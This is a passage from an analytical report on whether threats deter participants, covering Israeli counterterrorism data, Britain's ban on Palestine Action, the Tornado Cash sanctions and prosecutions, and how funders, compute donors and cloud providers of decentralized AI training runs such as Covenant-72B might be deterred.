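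Most of the repression affected everyone, but over the whole period there is no sign that it had worse results than repression of suspects. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the study's findings were especially true of actions affecting the general population. In these figures, that is true of conciliation but not of repression.

Dugan and Chenoweth looked at each period separately and found that repression did not reduce attacks in any of them. During the second intifada, attacks rose significantly after months with more repression and fell after months with more conciliation. Religious groups, which many people assume don't respond to concessions, carried out most of the attacks in those years. The concessions may have influenced the groups' supporters instead.

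The results for conciliation are less encouraging over the full period. With all conciliatory actions combined, the estimated number of attacks rises until Israel takes about eight actions in a month, then falls. The curve is symmetrical, so attacks return to the level expected without conciliation only at about 16 actions, more than twice the monthly average. The initial rise could be due to chance, but on these estimates a government that stopped after a few conciliatory actions had little reason to expect fewer attacks.

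The data are also crude because they count very different actions equally. Signing a peace accord and expressing optimism each count as one conciliatory action, while firing missiles and denying responsibility each count as one repressive action. The estimates are therefore averages across these actions, and a particular kind of repression could still have worked, as punitive house demolitions may have done for a month.

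Here too, it is uncertain whether Israel's actions caused the changes in attacks. If Israeli intelligence expected a wave of bombings, the army would probably have raided more homes beforehand, and attacks would then have risen after the raids even if the raids had prevented some. Israel may likewise have made concessions when it expected calm. Controlling for past attacks accounts for the government's reactions to recent violence, but not for actions it took because of warnings about future attacks.

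Coe and colleagues provide more direct evidence about supporters by comparing changes in support for Hamas and the Provisional IRA with the concessions that Israel and Britain made. When concessions gave supporters part of what they wanted but left the groups' main demands unmet, support for violence fell, and so did the violence. Supporters said they understood that the violence had to be curtailed if they were to keep their gains.

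They also believed that violence had won the concessions. A government that makes peace through concessions may teach its opponents that backing terrorism works, and studies that cover only the following months or years could miss this harm.

### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

Britain is now testing a threat against public support at home. Palestine Action is a British group that breaks into and damages the premises of companies it links to Israel's military. It has mainly targeted Elbit Systems UK, an arms company, but also banks, including Barclays.

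On June 20, 2025, three activists broke into RAF Brize Norton, an air force base, and damaged two military planes with spray paint. The home secretary, Yvette Cooper, confirmed the same day that she would ban the group. A panel of government experts had already concluded in March that the case favored a ban, so the raid was not the only reason for it. The ban took effect on July 5.

Belonging to Palestine Action or supporting it can now bring up to 14 years in prison, according to GB News' *Proscribing Palestine Action as terror group ruled lawful* (2026). Displaying a sign that arouses reasonable suspicion of support is a separate offense with a maximum sentence of six months. Police had arrested more than 3,000 people by November 2026, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). Most of them had held signs at protests.

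People disagree about whether Palestine Action is a terrorist group. Under British law, serious damage to property for a political cause can count as terrorism, even if nobody intends to endanger life. Officials judged that three of the group's 385 actions over five years met the legal definition. All three damaged defense companies' premises, in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol. Kosmin (2026), writing for a barristers' chambers, notes that Huda Ammori, the co-founder who challenged the ban, did not dispute in the lower courts that the group was "concerned in terrorism" in the legal sense.

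The government argues that the group went beyond ordinary protest. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) describes secret cells and an "Underground Manual" that advised on smashing things with sledgehammers. The judges thought the group was trying to intimidate a lawful business into closing, was endangering the public as well as property, and was becoming more serious in its actions. They found no less intrusive measure that would have been adequate. Two Jewish organizations also told the Supreme Court that activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses.

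Critics reply that a government can prosecute people for burglary and criminal damage without turning peaceful supporters into terrorism suspects. Ammori's barrister argued that the group's aims were compatible with liberal democratic values. The Jewish Bloc, which campaigns for Palestinian rights, rejected the claim that Palestine Action had targeted the Jewish community as a "fundamental fallacy" that confuses opposition to Israel with antisemitism. Green objected in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law* that ministers now had broad powers under an already broad law.

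The courts have disagreed too. In February 2026 the High Court ruled the ban unlawful because Cooper had misapplied her own policy and interfered too much with free speech and assembly. The ban stayed in force during the government's appeal. In June five Court of Appeal judges unanimously upheld the ban, saying the High Court had given too little weight to the minister's judgment and to future risks. The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on November 4 and 5 and reserved its decision.

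### Did the threat reduce open support?

Euronews' *UK Supreme Court to hear appeal against ban on Palestine Action group* (2026) reported that the ban had failed to quell support. People were still defying it. Israel National News' *UK court allows Palestine Action appeal as 117 arrested at movement's protest* (2026) reported that police arrested 117 people at a London protest in July 2026, on the day news came that the Supreme Court would hear the case. Police arrested another 27 outside the Supreme Court on the first day of the hearing, 16 months after the ban took effect.

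Arrests are a poor measure of deterrence, though, because they leave out anyone the threat kept at home. The drop from 117 to 27 arrests does not show that the threat was starting to work either, since the two protests may have differed in size and police decide how many people to detain. A proper test would estimate how many people would have openly supported the group without the ban.

The ban also gave people a new reason to hold a sign. Some protesters may have cared little about Palestine Action until the government made supporting it a crime. They may partly want to be arrested, because arrest draws attention to the law. In the decision rule, the punishment then raises B, the value of acting, as well as C. This would be a form of backlash, though a person holding a sign gives the group much less practical help than one who joins a break-in.

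The threat may work better on people who do not want to break the law. The ban leaves them free to protest for the Palestinians, against the Israeli government or against Elbit. But they may not know which slogans are safe, and may decide that one more placard is not worth even a small risk of arrest. The Court of Appeal accepted that the ban would have this "chilling effect" on lawful speech, but judged the effect acceptable. A law that frightens cautious people more than committed ones can therefore reduce public debate without making the group's active supporters give up.

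More than 700 prosecutions of supporters were due to go ahead after the June ruling, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (2026). The sentences may affect how seriously other people take the threat.

The government wanted the ban to do more than reduce the number of protest signs. The Court of Appeal said it could disrupt the group's recruitment, finances and operations, but that was a forecast. Even if the ban has increased open support, it could have reduced break-ins by frightening recruits or donors. To find out, researchers would have to compare break-ins before and after the ban, and check whether the same activists had carried on under another name.

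## What happened when governments threatened the separate roles in a decentralized software project?

In August 2022 the US Treasury applied designation, which it had long used against donors and charities, to a computer program called Tornado Cash. The program hides where payments come from on Ethereum, a public network for digital money. Like a decentralized AI project, it depends on developers, investors, users and computer owners in many countries, and its developers cannot take back what they published. American and Dutch authorities threatened people in several of these roles. Because Ethereum records every transaction publicly, researchers could see how some of them reacted.

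### How Tornado Cash works and who runs it

Ethereum keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers store and anyone can read. The ledger shows addresses instead of names, but anyone who learns who owns an address can look up every payment made from it.

Tornado Cash hides the link between two addresses by pooling money. A user who wants to move 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, privately sends it to a pool that accepts only deposits of exactly 100 ether, and gets a secret key. Later she uses the key to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. If she is the pool's only depositor, anyone can guess whose money it is, but if there are 1,000 depositors, the chance that it came from any one of them is one in 1,000. Each user's privacy therefore depends on how many other people use the pool.

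*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a US appeals court opinion, gives examples of lawful uses of Tornado Cash. One man used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would target him. Another used it after someone linked his cryptocurrency activity to his physical address. Thieves also need privacy, and North Korean hackers have used Tornado Cash to launder stolen currency.

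The pools are smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that run automatically when somebody sends them a transaction. The developers uploaded them in 2019 and could change them at first. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Since then nobody has been able to alter the pools, delete them or shut anyone out without changing Ethereum itself.

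Other parts of the project still need people. A withdrawal costs a network fee, and a user who sends ether to her new address to pay it may reveal that the address is hers. Relayers pay the fee for her and deduct it, plus a charge of their own, from the withdrawal. Anyone can become a relayer by putting up some TORN, the project's token.

| Role | What people in it do | Power over the pools |
|---|---|---|
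| Developers | Write the code, pay for supporting services and promote the project | None since 2020 |
| Investors and token holders | Hold TORN, which they can sell or use to vote on optional features | None |
| Relayers | Forward withdrawals for a fee | None, and users can do without them |
| Block builders | Assemble transactions into blocks for the blockchain | Can leave Tornado Cash transactions out of their own blocks |
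| Block proposers | Choose which builder's block to add next | Can refuse blocks from builders who include such transactions |
| Users | Deposit and withdraw money | Provide the crowd that hides everyone else |

### What did the sanctions do to users and token holders?

The Treasury announced the sanctions on August 8 in *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022). It said Tornado Cash had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. Americans could no longer deal with Tornado Cash. The Treasury added that the goal of sanctions is "to bring about a positive change in behavior". The pools could not change, so any effect had to come through the people around them.

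*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured the effect using Ethereum's records from January 2020 to December 2023. Use of the pools dropped by about 72% and stayed low.

| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
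| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Token holders reacted just as quickly. TORN's total market value was about $40 million the day before the announcement and fell by about 60% over the next few days. For comparison, the price fell by 40% in May 2023, when an attacker seized control of the project's voting system. But the token holders' losses did not affect the pools, because holders could not change the pools by voting, and most had never registered to vote.

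Fear of punishment explains only part of the fall in Tornado Cash's use. Its main websites went offline, and some large exchanges blocked transactions with its addresses. Some users who did not fear punishment may still have stopped because they could not use the pools without a website.

Brownworth and colleagues argue that Tornado Cash remained viable because the pools refilled after an initial rush of withdrawals. Three of the four ether pools were larger, on average, after the sanctions than before. This comparison probably overstates the recovery, because the earlier average goes back to January 2020, when the pools were new and small. A pool could exceed that average without returning to its size in the summer of 2022. Users also made more withdrawals than deposits after the sanctions, so the total number of deposits left in the pools fell. The fourth pool, which took deposits of 100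 ether and held most of the money, averaged about 4,300 ether less than before, while the other three together averaged about 2,400 more.

The Treasury wanted to stop launderers, but the study cannot distinguish them from other users. DL News' *Do Tornado Cash sanctions work?* cites an expert who said that illicit actors were still using the service. That would be unsurprising, because an American with a job and a bank account has a lot to lose by violating sanctions, whereas the Lazarus Group had been under sanctions since 2019. The new threat added very little to the hackers' C, the harm of punishment in the earlier decision rule. Scaring off lawful users may still have hurt the hackers by leaving them a smaller crowd to hide in. If so, the sanctions worked against criminals partly by depriving law-abiding people of their privacy.

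Some people could not avoid the threat even by behaving well. Willett points out that anyone can send ether to an address without its owner's consent, so a person could become liable because a stranger had paid them through Tornado Cash. Others already had money in the pools and needed a government license to withdraw it.

### One willing builder was enough

Tornado Cash cannot work unless somebody adds its transactions to the blockchain. Builders collect pending transactions into blocks and offer them to proposers. For each new block, the network picks a proposer at random from people who have locked up ether as a security deposit. Services called relays, which are separate from Tornado Cash's own relayers, pass the blocks between builders and proposers.

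Some intermediaries complied soon after the sanctions. *Blockchain Transaction Censorship*, by Wang, Xiong and Knottenbelt, notes that some financial platforms and people who add transactions to blockchains began censoring transactions linked to Tornado Cash. But a transaction needs only one builder willing to put it in a block and one proposer willing to add that block to the chain. Basile Sportif, a software founder quoted in The Defiant, said that 48% of proposers would include such a transaction and that the rest would build on those blocks anyway. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a transaction that 48% of blocks will accept waits about 25 seconds on average.

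On August 17, 2023, a federal court in Texas ruled that the Treasury could sanction smart contracts. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun leaving out Tornado Cash transactions, according to Brownworth and colleagues. From then until early December, Titan Builder handled nearly all of the Tornado Cash transactions that the large builders processed. Titan had built only 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks since starting in February, but a transaction that 10.6% of blocks accept waits slightly under two minutes on average.

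Ethereum's builders are an extreme case of replaceability. Users wait an extra minute or two when nine builders in ten refuse their transactions, but if the last large builder also refuses, they have to rely on much smaller builders or on proposers who assemble their own blocks. Brownworth and colleagues therefore consider Ethereum's resistance to censorship fragile. But anyone can become a builder, and Titan had grown to a tenth of the market in less than a year, so another builder might have replaced it.

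They think the builders changed course because the ruling made the law clearer. This is plausible, because the sanctions were already a year old and builders may have doubted their validity. But American authorities arrested Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, on August 23, six days after the ruling. The builders' change came in late August, and the study's weekly data cannot separate the two events. Either could have raised q, the builders' estimate of the chance of punishment. The distinction matters because the ruling was about whether the sanctions were legal, whereas the arrest showed that the government was willing to jail somebody.

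Proposers hardly reacted. The two largest, who together added about 40% of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some smaller ones never accepted any. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), by two of the study's authors, argues that refusing these transactions would have been easy. A proposer cannot see a block's contents before choosing it but can see who built it, and by late 2023, avoiding Titan's blocks was usually enough to avoid the transactions.

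Money does not seem to explain why the large proposers continued, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions carried fees 15% to 23% lower than other blocks. The researchers conclude that the large proposers acted on principle. Some industry leaders did express such principles. Brian Armstrong, head of the American exchange Coinbase, said he would rather close the company's proposing service than censor transactions, according to The Block's *Ethereum is grappling with the risk of censorship after the Merge*. But habit could also explain it. A proposer who automatically takes the best offer will accept Tornado Cash transactions without thinking about them. Lower average fees do not rule this out, because they do not show that any proposer turned down a better offer.

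The large proposers may also have acted legally. American sanctions mostly bind Americans, and Ethereum's records do not show where anyone lives. Even for Americans, it was unclear whether adding a block that contained a sanctioned transaction counted as dealing with Tornado Cash.

### Why the sanctions ended

Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury a month after the announcement. They lost in the Texas court but won on appeal in the Fifth Circuit on November 26, 2024. The 1977 law behind the sanctions lets the president block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. Judge Don Willett wrote for the court that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership requires at least some control. Nobody controls the pools or can keep anyone else from using them, so the court held that they are not property. Willett also observed that the sanctions did not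 stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money.

The Texas court had compared smart contracts to vending machines, which sell goods without a shopkeeper. The appeals court rejected this comparison because a vending machine has an owner, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains. The Treasury also argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools. The judges replied that relayers and token holders could earn fees from a separate relayer registry, but not from the pools.

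The Treasury did not appeal. On March 21, 2025, it removed Tornado Cash from the list, citing "novel legal and policy issues", and told the Texas court in a *Notice* (2025) that the case was moot. The next month the court nonetheless held the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government remained deeply concerned about North Korean hacking and money laundering, according to Axios' *Treasury delists crypto privacy tool from sanctions list* (2025).

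The ruling protected the pools but not the people around them. A notice from OFAC (2025), the Treasury's sanctions office, shows that Roman Semenov, a third founder of Tornado Cash, stayed on the sanctions list. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) pointed out that the authorities could still pursue individuals, and that people are always involved in a technology.

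### Prosecuting the developers

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, another founder, within days of the sanctions. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The judges held him responsible for how he and his partners had designed the software, and did not accept its automatic operation as an excuse. He appealed, and in February 2025 a court released him under electronic monitoring while he prepared his case.

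Storm's trial in New York depended more on what he did after the code was public. According to *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the founders paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million in profits. They kept going after the FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for stealing hundreds of millions of dollars that were passing through Tornado Cash. Prosecutors said Storm knew about more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, well below the $7 billion in the sanctions announcement.

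On August 6, 2025, the jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions, according to the law firm Willkie (2025), which cited the verdict form. Prosecutors could therefore try him again on both. In September 2025, Storm asked the judge to acquit him despite the verdict.

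No threat could have made the founders switch off the pools, because they had given up that ability two years before the first arrest. They could still have stopped paying for the supporting services, promoting them and collecting money. Punishing the founders now cannot close the pools either, so any further deterrent effect has to be on other developers. The case also provides little evidence about people who only provide money, since no outside investor was charged.

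### Can publishing code be a crime?

Amanda Tuminelli, who runs the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group for decentralized finance, criticized the laundering and sanctions charges against Storm. In CryptoSlate's *Jury convicts Roman Storm on unlicensed money transmission*, she called the idea that developers are responsible for strangers' use of their code "inaccurate, dangerous, and limitless". Someone who publishes a program cannot know everyone who will use it. If developers are liable for their users' crimes, then people who write encryption software or web browsers might be liable too.

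Prosecutors answered that Storm ran a business and knew it was moving stolen money. On that view, publishing the code alone would not have been a crime. Jay Clayton, the US attorney leading the case, said that criminals who use new technology for old crimes cast an unfair shadow on lawful innovators. The objection about web browsers is weak when someone keeps paying for and profiting from a service after learning about particular thefts. It is stronger in the Dutch case, where the software's design was a large part of the reason for convicting Pertsev.

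Two weeks after Storm's conviction, Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the US Justice Department's criminal division, said that merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime. That might reassure developers who only publish code, but those who also run a website or take a fee have to guess when a prosecutor would infer ill intent. The next administration may also take a different view.

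There is some evidence that other people were frightened. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, took down Tornado Cash's code after the sanctions. It restored the code in September 2022, after the Treasury explained that people could still work with it as long as they did not use it to move money. In April 2024 American prosecutors charged the founders of Samourai Wallet, a privacy tool for the digital currency Bitcoin. Within days the company behind a similar tool, Wasabi Wallet, blocked American users, and in June it shut down its mixing service. These examples do not show how many developers abandoned a project or never started one, or whether the lost projects would mostly have served launderers or people like the donor to Ukraine.

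Developers who carry on have been getting conflicting legal signals. After the verdict, Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) urged people who build or run such services to ask a lawyer whether they need a money transmitting license. Developers benefit from the appeals court's reasoning if they give up control of their software, but it would probably not protect projects that keep some control, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* adds that some legislation requires decentralized organizations to keep their smart contracts open to changes, which may expose those contracts to sanctions.

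A team that can still change its code can fix a flaw or block a known thief, but the government can sanction that code more easily. Locking the code may protect it from sanctions, but it also leaves the team unable to stop abuse. Prosecutors charged Storm and Pertsev even though the pools were locked.

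## Could the funders and compute donors of decentralized AI be deterred?

The Tornado Cash pools kept running after the founders' arrests because they needed hardly any upkeep. Training an AI model, by contrast, takes expensive chips and electricity for weeks or months, so people have to keep paying for it and keep the computers on. A government that frightened enough of these people could stop a model before it was finished. Once a project has published the model, anyone can copy it, and punishing those who paid for it will not make it disappear.

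Nobody appears to have applied role-by-role deterrence to AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) discusses customer checks and export controls in general terms but does not cover what each kind of participant stands to lose. Any claim about which threats would deter funders and compute donors is therefore an inference from the research on terrorism and Tornado Cash.

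### Who does what in a decentralized AI project?

In March 2026 a company called Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's staff wrote the code with researchers from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. At least 70 compute donors, meaning people or firms that lend computing power to a shared project, took part. They earned tokens on Bittensor, a blockchain network that hosts many AI projects, so people who buy those tokens help pay for the work.

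Other projects get their money and computers elsewhere. Nous Research, an American company, has raised venture capital. It coordinates its training network, Psyche, through smart contracts on the Solana blockchain, according to Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*. Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, is training its largest model on donated chips.

Kryś and colleagues (2025) use "decentralised" only for training without a central coordinator, which they said no project had fully achieved. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model that anyone could help train from home. But the training still relied on one service, the Authorizer, to admit every computer and tell it which part of the model to work on.

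### How training over the internet works

Training usually takes place in one data center. Each chip processes some text, calculates how the model's parameters should change, and shares the result with the other chips before continuing. They do this several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. Home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way, at a typical home upload speed, would take 5,000 years.

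Projects get around the problem by letting the computers work separately for longer and then exchange much smaller updates. Covenant-72B's training repeated a cycle of about 21 minutes:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different text for 30 steps, which takes 20 minutes.
2. Each participant's software works out how much every parameter has changed. It sends only the largest changes, 64 out of every 4,096, in heavily rounded form, and saves the rest to add to the next update. The update is then more than 146 times smaller.
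3. A program called a validator tests some of the updates on samples of text, scores the participants, and selects up to 20 contributions.
4. All the participants download the selected updates and apply their average, so everyone has the same model again.

Without the compression, the last step would usually be equivalent to averaging the participants' models:

new model = old model − average of (old model − each participant's model)

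The exchange took about 70 seconds, so the computers spent 94.5% of the time training. However, the method wastes some of that work. Epoch AI notes that going from one group of chips to eight has had the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If the trend continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as the same run in a data center.

Each Covenant-72B participant held the whole model, which required at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that such a machine rents for about $50 an hour. Pluralis-8B instead divided the model into seven stages and put them on different computers. A participant needed only enough memory for one stage, so most of the chips were consumer graphics cards. With this design, far more people could replace a donor who leaves.

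### How large are the runs?

The table estimates each run's computing with the usual rule of six operations per parameter for every token (a piece of a word) in the training text. For Marin, it uses the total for the planned run given in Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The last column assumes a frontier model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a round figure that fits this gap.

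| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Source of computers | Operations | Share of frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved machines at a time | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70 participants, about 17 at a time | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
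| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributed computers | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.005% |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 rented chips | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.0001% |
| Marin (for comparison) | 535 billion | About 18 trillion | 11 large Nvidia systems | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |

Orion-100B has the most parameters of the training runs done over the internet, but it was only a test. Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days to save money, far too early for the model to be useful.

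Epoch AI found that the computing used in internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because the projects would have to gather an enormous number of chips. It thinks today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. Frontier runs have grown since Epoch AI made its estimate, so the shares in the table are probably too high for late 2026.

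### Venture funds

Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million in venture capital across six decentralized AI startups by mid-2025. Nous Research accounted for $50 million, almost all of it from Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. Earlier investors had put in $20 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025). In July 2026 Nous was close to raising at least $75 million more from other investors, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026).

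A venture fund has even more to protect than the financiers Levey described. It has investors, a portfolio of other companies and a reputation that helps it find new deals. It often announces its investments, so a government can find it easily. It can also invest elsewhere if the law changes.

But a fund may gain much more from backing a decentralized AI project than a bank gains from serving a charity. Nous's valuation rose from $1 billion in April 2025 to a reported $1.5 billion in July 2026. If the two figures are comparable, a $50 million stake gained up to $25 million on paper. For that much, an investor might accept a legal risk that no bank would accept for a few thousand dollars in fees.

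American investment rules already cover some AI companies, but only Chinese ones. Since January 2025, the US Treasury has required Americans to report many investments in Chinese companies developing AI systems that take more than 10²³ operations to train. It bans such investments if training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, or if the system is for certain military or surveillance uses, regardless of training compute. If a Chinese company had trained Covenant-72B for ordinary purposes, an American fund could have invested in it but would have had to report the investment. The rule does not stop American funds from investing in Nous Research.

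Sanctions could reach further. The Treasury could designate a foreign project and forbid Americans to pay it, as it did with Tornado Cash. However, the law behind those sanctions requires a foreign interest, so it is poorly suited to an American startup with American investors. Threats can discourage future investment, but they cannot recover money that a project has already spent.

How easily a project could replace a funder who was scared off depends on the size of the run. At Covenant-72B's published pace, 17 participants would need about 80 days to process the training text. At $50 an hour each, the computing would cost roughly $1.6 million, not counting staff or failed experiments. Many investors and some individuals could pay that. A run at the frontier in the table would cost about $1.7 billion at the same price. The few institutions able to pay that would be large, well known and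 cautious about the law. Threats to funders would therefore probably do little to stop the small runs that exist today, but could do much more to stop a very large one.

A project can also save money by starting with a model that somebody else has paid for. Nous Research built Hermes 4.3 by further training an open-weight model with 36 billion parameters from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Nous's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* calls it the company's first production model to have this further training done entirely on Psyche. Deterring Nous's investors would not have made the ByteDance model unavailable.

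### Foundations, public computers and paying customers

Marin shows how much one donor can matter. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) credits a gift of computing from the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang. The planned run uses nearly six times as much computing as Covenant-72B. According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), Marin's full-time staff grew from one to ten in the year before the launch. A team that small could hardly have bought this much computing with its own money.

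A foundation has a public name and a tax exemption to protect, and it earns no profit from the model, so it might withdraw after a quiet call from an official, before any law passed. In that respect it is easier to deter than a venture fund, and it is also harder to replace. But it is a poor match for a secret terrorist financier, because the Huangs' foundation gave openly to a project that publishes its code, data and results during training.

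Governments also provide computing power. Simpson's *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (2026) describes training a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in the European Union. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that a Swiss public consortium has also trained and released a model using public supercomputers. If the US government deterred an American foundation, a European project might still get computing power from a European government, and the US would have to use diplomacy to persuade that government to stop.

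Companies can also pay for research by selling products and services. Prime Intellect, which organized INTELLECT-1, now sells training, computing power and access to AI models. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) reports that the company's coding agent was downloaded more than 300,000 times in about two months. A company with paying customers depends less on any one investor, but a government can also pressure those customers and the banks that process their payments.

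### Token buyers

Token buyers range from individuals to companies. Yuma, a subsidiary of the cryptocurrency investment company DCG, has more than $200 million committed to the Bittensor network, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*.

These buyers have little to fear from American securities law, because its main purpose is to protect them. Under a Supreme Court test from 1946, an arrangement can count as a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from other people's work. If a token sale meets that test, the seller has to register it or qualify for an exemption, and buyers may be able to get their money back. The law can frighten founders and exchanges, but the main risk for an ordinary buyer is that the token's price falls.

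Regulators can also influence how easily new money comes in. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes a US Securities and Exchange Commission review of a proposed exchange-traded fund that would hold Bittensor's token, TAO. Such a fund would let people invest through an ordinary brokerage account, so rejecting it would keep some of them out without threatening anyone.

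Token buyers can leave quickly. On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was quitting Bittensor, and Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15% within two hours, from $338 to $285, before recovering to $294. But Alliance News' *Astrid Intelligence positive despite Bittensor volatility* (2026) reports that a London company involved in the network was still optimistic two weeks later.

A falling token price could hurt Bittensor more than it hurt Tornado Cash, whose pools did not depend on the value of its token. Suppose a compute donor spends $50 an hour and earns $55 in TAO, Bittensor's token. If TAO falls from $338 to $294, the reward drops to about $48 and the donor starts losing money. A government could therefore drive donors away by scaring off people who would buy TAO, without threatening any donor directly. The lower price would also hurt every other project that pays its participants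 in TAO.

### Volunteers

Folding@home is the best evidence of how many people might lend their computers for free. At its peak, volunteers provided about 280,000 graphics processors to simulate proteins for medical research. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days of computing at that peak would supply 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 40 times as many as training Covenant-72B took. Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is very different work, so the same machines would probably achieve less.

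Most volunteers would be easy to deter. They have homes and jobs to lose, and a single graphics card makes almost no difference to whether the model succeeds. Like the small donors in Limodio's study of Pakistan, many may know little about how others will use what they give. A credible warning of prosecution might be enough to make them stop donating compute.

But losing a few volunteers would not stop a run. During Pluralis-8B's 40 days of training, computers joined 669 times and left 607 times, or about 15 departures a day, and training continued at a steady rate. In smaller experiments, Avraham and colleagues found that results got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the computers took part in the exchanges, and that they recovered once the system dropped the failing computers.

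Those departures were probably mostly unrelated. A new law could make hundreds of people leave on the same day and keep their replacements away, which is a much harder test than Pluralis-8B faced. The law would also frighten people helping with harmless models, since volunteers cannot easily tell which models the authorities would object to.

Threatening Pluralis Research would be simpler than threatening each volunteer. Its Authorizer admitted every computer, much as a single charity collects money from donors whom the police could never trace individually. But Pluralis has published its code, and the basic training software can work without the company's extra services. Somebody else could run a new version, so closing Pluralis would probably delay volunteers more than stop them.

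### Cloud companies and other paid providers

Cloud companies resemble the banks that gave in easily to Levey's threats, because they have valuable businesses to protect and no commitment to any particular model. Macrocosmos rented 48 chips for Orion-100B from several providers, in five American data centers. At $1.25 an hour per chip, two days of training would have cost about $3,000, and no provider would risk a large fine for its share of that.

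Covenant-72B also relied on Cloudflare, an American internet company, for the storage through which its participants exchanged updates. Cloudflare presumably earned very little from the project. If it had refused to serve the participants, they would have needed to find storage elsewhere, which would have been a nuisance, but storage is not scarce.

Governments have been slower to require customer identity checks from cloud companies than from banks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. Kryś and colleagues complained the following year that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly. They were particularly worried that a developer could split a run among several providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance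 of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting up bank transactions to avoid money-laundering reports. Identity checks at one company would not reveal the whole run, so providers would need some way to share information.

Some compute providers already face penalties under export law. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that supplying computing power to train a model may require a license if the supplier knows the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in countries including China. As with material support, liability depends on what the supplier knows. This gives honest providers a clear way to avoid penalties, but providers that don't ask what a model is for may also think they have little to fear.

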